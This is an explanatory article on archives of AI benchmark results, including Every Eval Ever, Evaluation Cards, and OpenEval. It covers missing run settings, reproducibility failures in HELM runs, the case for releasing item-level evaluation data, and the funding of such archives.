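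Each record gets its own identifier, so the archive can hold two runs of the same test. Validation software checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, and it warns about likely duplicates, but it does not check whether the score is right. A record without a sampling temperature can still pass, with the gap marked, because a stricter rule would exclude most older results.

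Conversion can introduce errors. If a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numeric score for an item, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong. An analyst would have to check the attached raw data to distinguish a scoring failure from a wrong answer.

Nobody edits an accepted record, because earlier analyses may depend on it. A contributor corrects a mistake by adding a new record, which the maintainers link to the old one. If the source data were faulty, the old record stays, with a retraction notice and a reason. If a developer complained, for example, that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite the developer to submit another run. They would not decide which of two valid runs was correct. These rules were still a proposal in May 2026, and no dispute had yet arisen.

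### Missing settings

By 4 May 2026 the archive had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 reporting formats. The model count is too high because some models appear under several names. For example, the list of the 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The list also has an entry for "Human".

The inference platform, the service that ran the model, is missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows, which makes conflicting scores harder to explain. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, so this one source strongly affects the total. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, the platform appeared in 27% of rows and the temperature in 23%.

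Missing settings can change a conclusion about progress. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The archive has these scores for two successive Claude models, each with two scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model scores 9 points lower with CORE-Agent and 36 points higher with Claude Code. The percentages are consistent with a test of 45 tasks. If so, the fall is four tasks, which could easily be chance, and the rise is 16. If the archive had recorded one score per model without naming the scaffold, a reader might have seen a gain of 27 points or no change.

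Even a metric's name can be too vague. Researchers often measure how much damage they do by compressing a model with perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. If L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length:

perplexity = e^(L/N)

Some programs count N in tokens and others in words. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words on the same text, with the same value of L. Someone comparing the two scores could conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, even though it was unchanged.

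*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The researchers examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and merged different names for the same model or test. Their system also separates a benchmark from its parts. For instance, it traces a GPT-5 score of 99.4% on "MATH" to MATH-500, a smaller test.

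The researchers found that 96.5% of the results they checked lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The median benchmark's documentation also had only 10.7% of the information they looked for, equivalent to three of 28 fields.

These figures cover only what reached the database, so they may understate what evaluators published. For example, a paper can give the temperature in an appendix while the database takes only the score from a table. The same problem affects a comparison of 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider reported a score. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Outsiders may have been more careful, or more of their results may have come from harness logs, which include the settings automatically.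 Nobody had filled in some of the 28 fields, such as the link to a plan registered before the test, and these empty fields lower every benchmark's total.

Few scores had been checked independently. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues found 181 sets of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance variation, which is larger on small tests, and benchmarks that several organisations report may not be typical. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a second organisation would get the same score as the first.

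### Official and local runs compared

Batzner and colleagues used the archive to find out why repeated tests disagree. They took official results from HELM, Stanford's harness, for the open-weight models Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They then ran the models themselves on the same fourteen benchmarks, which gave 42 comparisons, and matched their results with HELM's item by item.

The comparison failed for all three models on Entity-Matching, which tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same product. Both runs had 1,000 examples, numbered in the same way, but the examples were entirely different. When the researchers computed a code from the text of each question and its reference answer, no code from the official run appeared in the local run.

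HELM's recipe builds a table of product pairs, picks 1,000 rows with a fixed random seed and numbers them by position. A newer version of pandas, a common data library, put the rows in a different order, so the same files, seed and recipe selected different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running the recipe with old and new versions of the software. A paired comparison based on the item numbers would have matched answers to unrelated questions, and no one could have detected the mistake from the numbers.

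On a reasoning test, Pythia's replies were empty in the official records and it scored zero, while in the local run it gave replies and got some answers right. Pythia had also replied in the official run, but each reply began with a line break, which the settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software deleted the whole reply before scoring. The official run had probably used a hosted service, and the local run used Hugging Face's software. Every Eval Ever's records showed the empty replies, but the researchers needed HELM's own files to find the cause.

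About 92% of the scores matched on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, for all three models. This is less impressive than it sounds. HELM deliberately samples WikiFact answers at random, with a temperature of 1. If a model has a chance p of success on each question in two independent runs, the expected agreement is:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 4%, that comes to 92.3%, almost all of it from questions the model fails both times. The two runs could agree this often even if their few successes fell on unrelated questions. The actual runs also differed because the official files contained one answer per question, although the settings specified five.

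Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not identify their cause. Possible causes include differences in the model files, numerical precision or serving software.

### OpenEval: questions with every response attached

Item-level data are optional in Every Eval Ever but central to OpenEval, which Jiang and colleagues created and describe in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. Each OpenEval entry contains one item, with its original text, reference answer and benchmark version, followed by all the responses to it. Each response comes with the exact input, the model, its settings and one or more scores.

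The original item is separate from the model's input because testers often add instructions or solved examples to the item. If a model's answer changes, a researcher can check whether the question changed or only the prompt. Contributors can also add a new model's response to an existing item without reorganising the older data.

OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. If every model had answered every item once, there would be about 71 million responses, so at least 85% of the possible model-item pairs are missing. The average item has about 67 responses. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

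This range affects which questions the archive can answer. Discrimination is a correlation across models, and for an item with no true relation to ability, its standard error is roughly:

1/√(M − 1)

This is about 0.32 with 11 models and about 0.06 with 252, so with only 11 models a useless item could easily look helpful or harmful by chance.

Jiang and colleagues used the archive to group items from bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction, by which models tended to succeed on them. An item might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another, a pattern that an average score would not have shown. The correct animal should not matter if the test measures only deduction, so models seem to differ partly in which animals they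 tend to name, perhaps because some more readily associate wolves with fear.

### Making item-level release the norm

Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should normally release item-level data with their average scores, where law and ethics allow. Every test run produces a record of the questions, conditions, responses and marks, but evaluators often discard it after calculating the average. Without that record, other researchers can't check whether a gain came from better reasoning, leaked questions or errors in the answer key, so each group that wants to find out has to collect the data again.

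According to the same paper, if evaluators used a common format, each study would add to the same body of evidence. Maintainers could see which items had become too easy or looked faulty and replace only those, as the analysis of MMLU's items suggests. This is a strong argument for keeping the data, but it doesn't show that people would use them well. Search researchers had shared TREC collections for years, but many still compared new methods with weak baselines.

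One objection to releasing test items is that they end up in future models' training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy also makes contamination hard to prevent, because honest developers can't filter out questions they don't know about. Outsiders can also use published responses to test a developer's claim that its training data are clean. For riskier material, Jiang and colleagues suggest withholding some items, giving access only to registered researchers who accept conditions, or publishing after a fixed delay.

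If the test items are released after a delay, the scores of models tested before the release stay sound, and anyone can audit them afterwards. But later models may train on the published items, so an embargo resolves the objection for checking past results but not for reusing the items on later models.

Controlled access can last longer, and it should prevent web crawlers from collecting the questions by accident. But it depends on every user following the terms, and anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to the model's developer. The responses also need protection, because a correct response can reveal the answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such safeguards have not yet been shown to work in practice.

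Combining these methods would probably be the best way to compare successive models. Evaluators could publish old items in full, keep a hidden set for new models, and release only the scores for each hidden item, labelled with a code. Other researchers could use those scores to make paired comparisons and calculate difficulty and discrimination. They could not check the hidden questions for errors, so the evaluators would need to give some trusted outsiders access.

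The other objection is that releasing data takes work. Jiang and colleagues reply that the model has already produced the responses, so nobody has to pay to run it again, and the evaluator only has to convert, check and upload them. This reply is convincing for a single release. But they accept that the archive as a whole needs continuing work to provide storage, make corrections, support contributors and add new responses to fill its gaps.

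### What archives can't repair

An archive can help to find invalid items but can't make them valid. Researchers can rescore stored responses with a corrected answer key, but this doesn't help if the question itself is faulty. In bAbI, for example, rescoring would not remove the effect of a preference for certain animals.

Unrecorded settings are also difficult to recover. Batzner and colleagues could explain the empty Pythia replies because HELM had kept its internal files. A score copied from a paper usually comes without such files, and the researchers who ran the test may no longer know which platform or snapshot they used. A blank field in a standard format at least shows readers that a setting is missing.

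Selective submission is harder to detect. Every Eval Ever records whether a developer or an outsider produced a score, but it can't show runs that a developer chose not to submit. Its coverage also depends on what people usually test. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most-tested systems, excluding human results. An average over the archive therefore describes the models and tests that people chose to report. Registering a plan before testing would reveal some missing results, but Reuel and colleagues found no links to such plans in their data.

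An archive can also contain many results but few that compare different models on the same test. Hugging Face supplied 27,444 results, exactly enough for six tests on 4,574 models. These appear to come from its Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave every model the same six tests, and they are excellent for comparing the open models on that leaderboard. Elsewhere, models have mostly taken tests from around the time they were released. Even Jiang and colleagues' comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro used a different group of models for each test.

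An archive can show which missing results would be most useful, such as an old model's score on a new test. Someone still has to run the test, which is possible only if the model is still available.

### Who pays for the upkeep

UK AISI supported Inspect Evals with public money in its early years, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the coordination of volunteers. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked to expand its team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Instead, UK AISI's contract for September to November provided £53,000, enough for 1.2 full-time staff. Arcadia estimated that just responding to users promptly would take about 1.5 times the engineering time it would have.

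Arcadia then raised $50,000 through Manifund, a funding website, from people who distribute donors' money. Two of them, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should support the project in the long term. The grant was meant to bring the budget for those three months to about £90,000.

By comparison, Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the tests in Every Eval Ever would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, or $368,000 with an expensive one. These figures assume 1,000 short questions per test and leave out the cost of agents and repeated runs, so the total could be much higher. Nobody would need to rerun everything, but even a modest reduction in duplicated testing could pay for a good deal of maintenance. However, the savings go to many groups, none of which has much reason to pay for the whole archive.

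Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work on OpenEval. Jiang and colleagues are considering a federated arrangement, in which several groups would share the work under common standards, but they expect that this would also need sustained funding. Every Eval Ever relies on a community of contributors, and a core group of maintainers has the final say. It rewards substantial contributions with co-authorship of the paper that accompanies a release. Co-authorship gives researchers a good reason to add a large set of results, but a weaker reason to repair a converter several years later.
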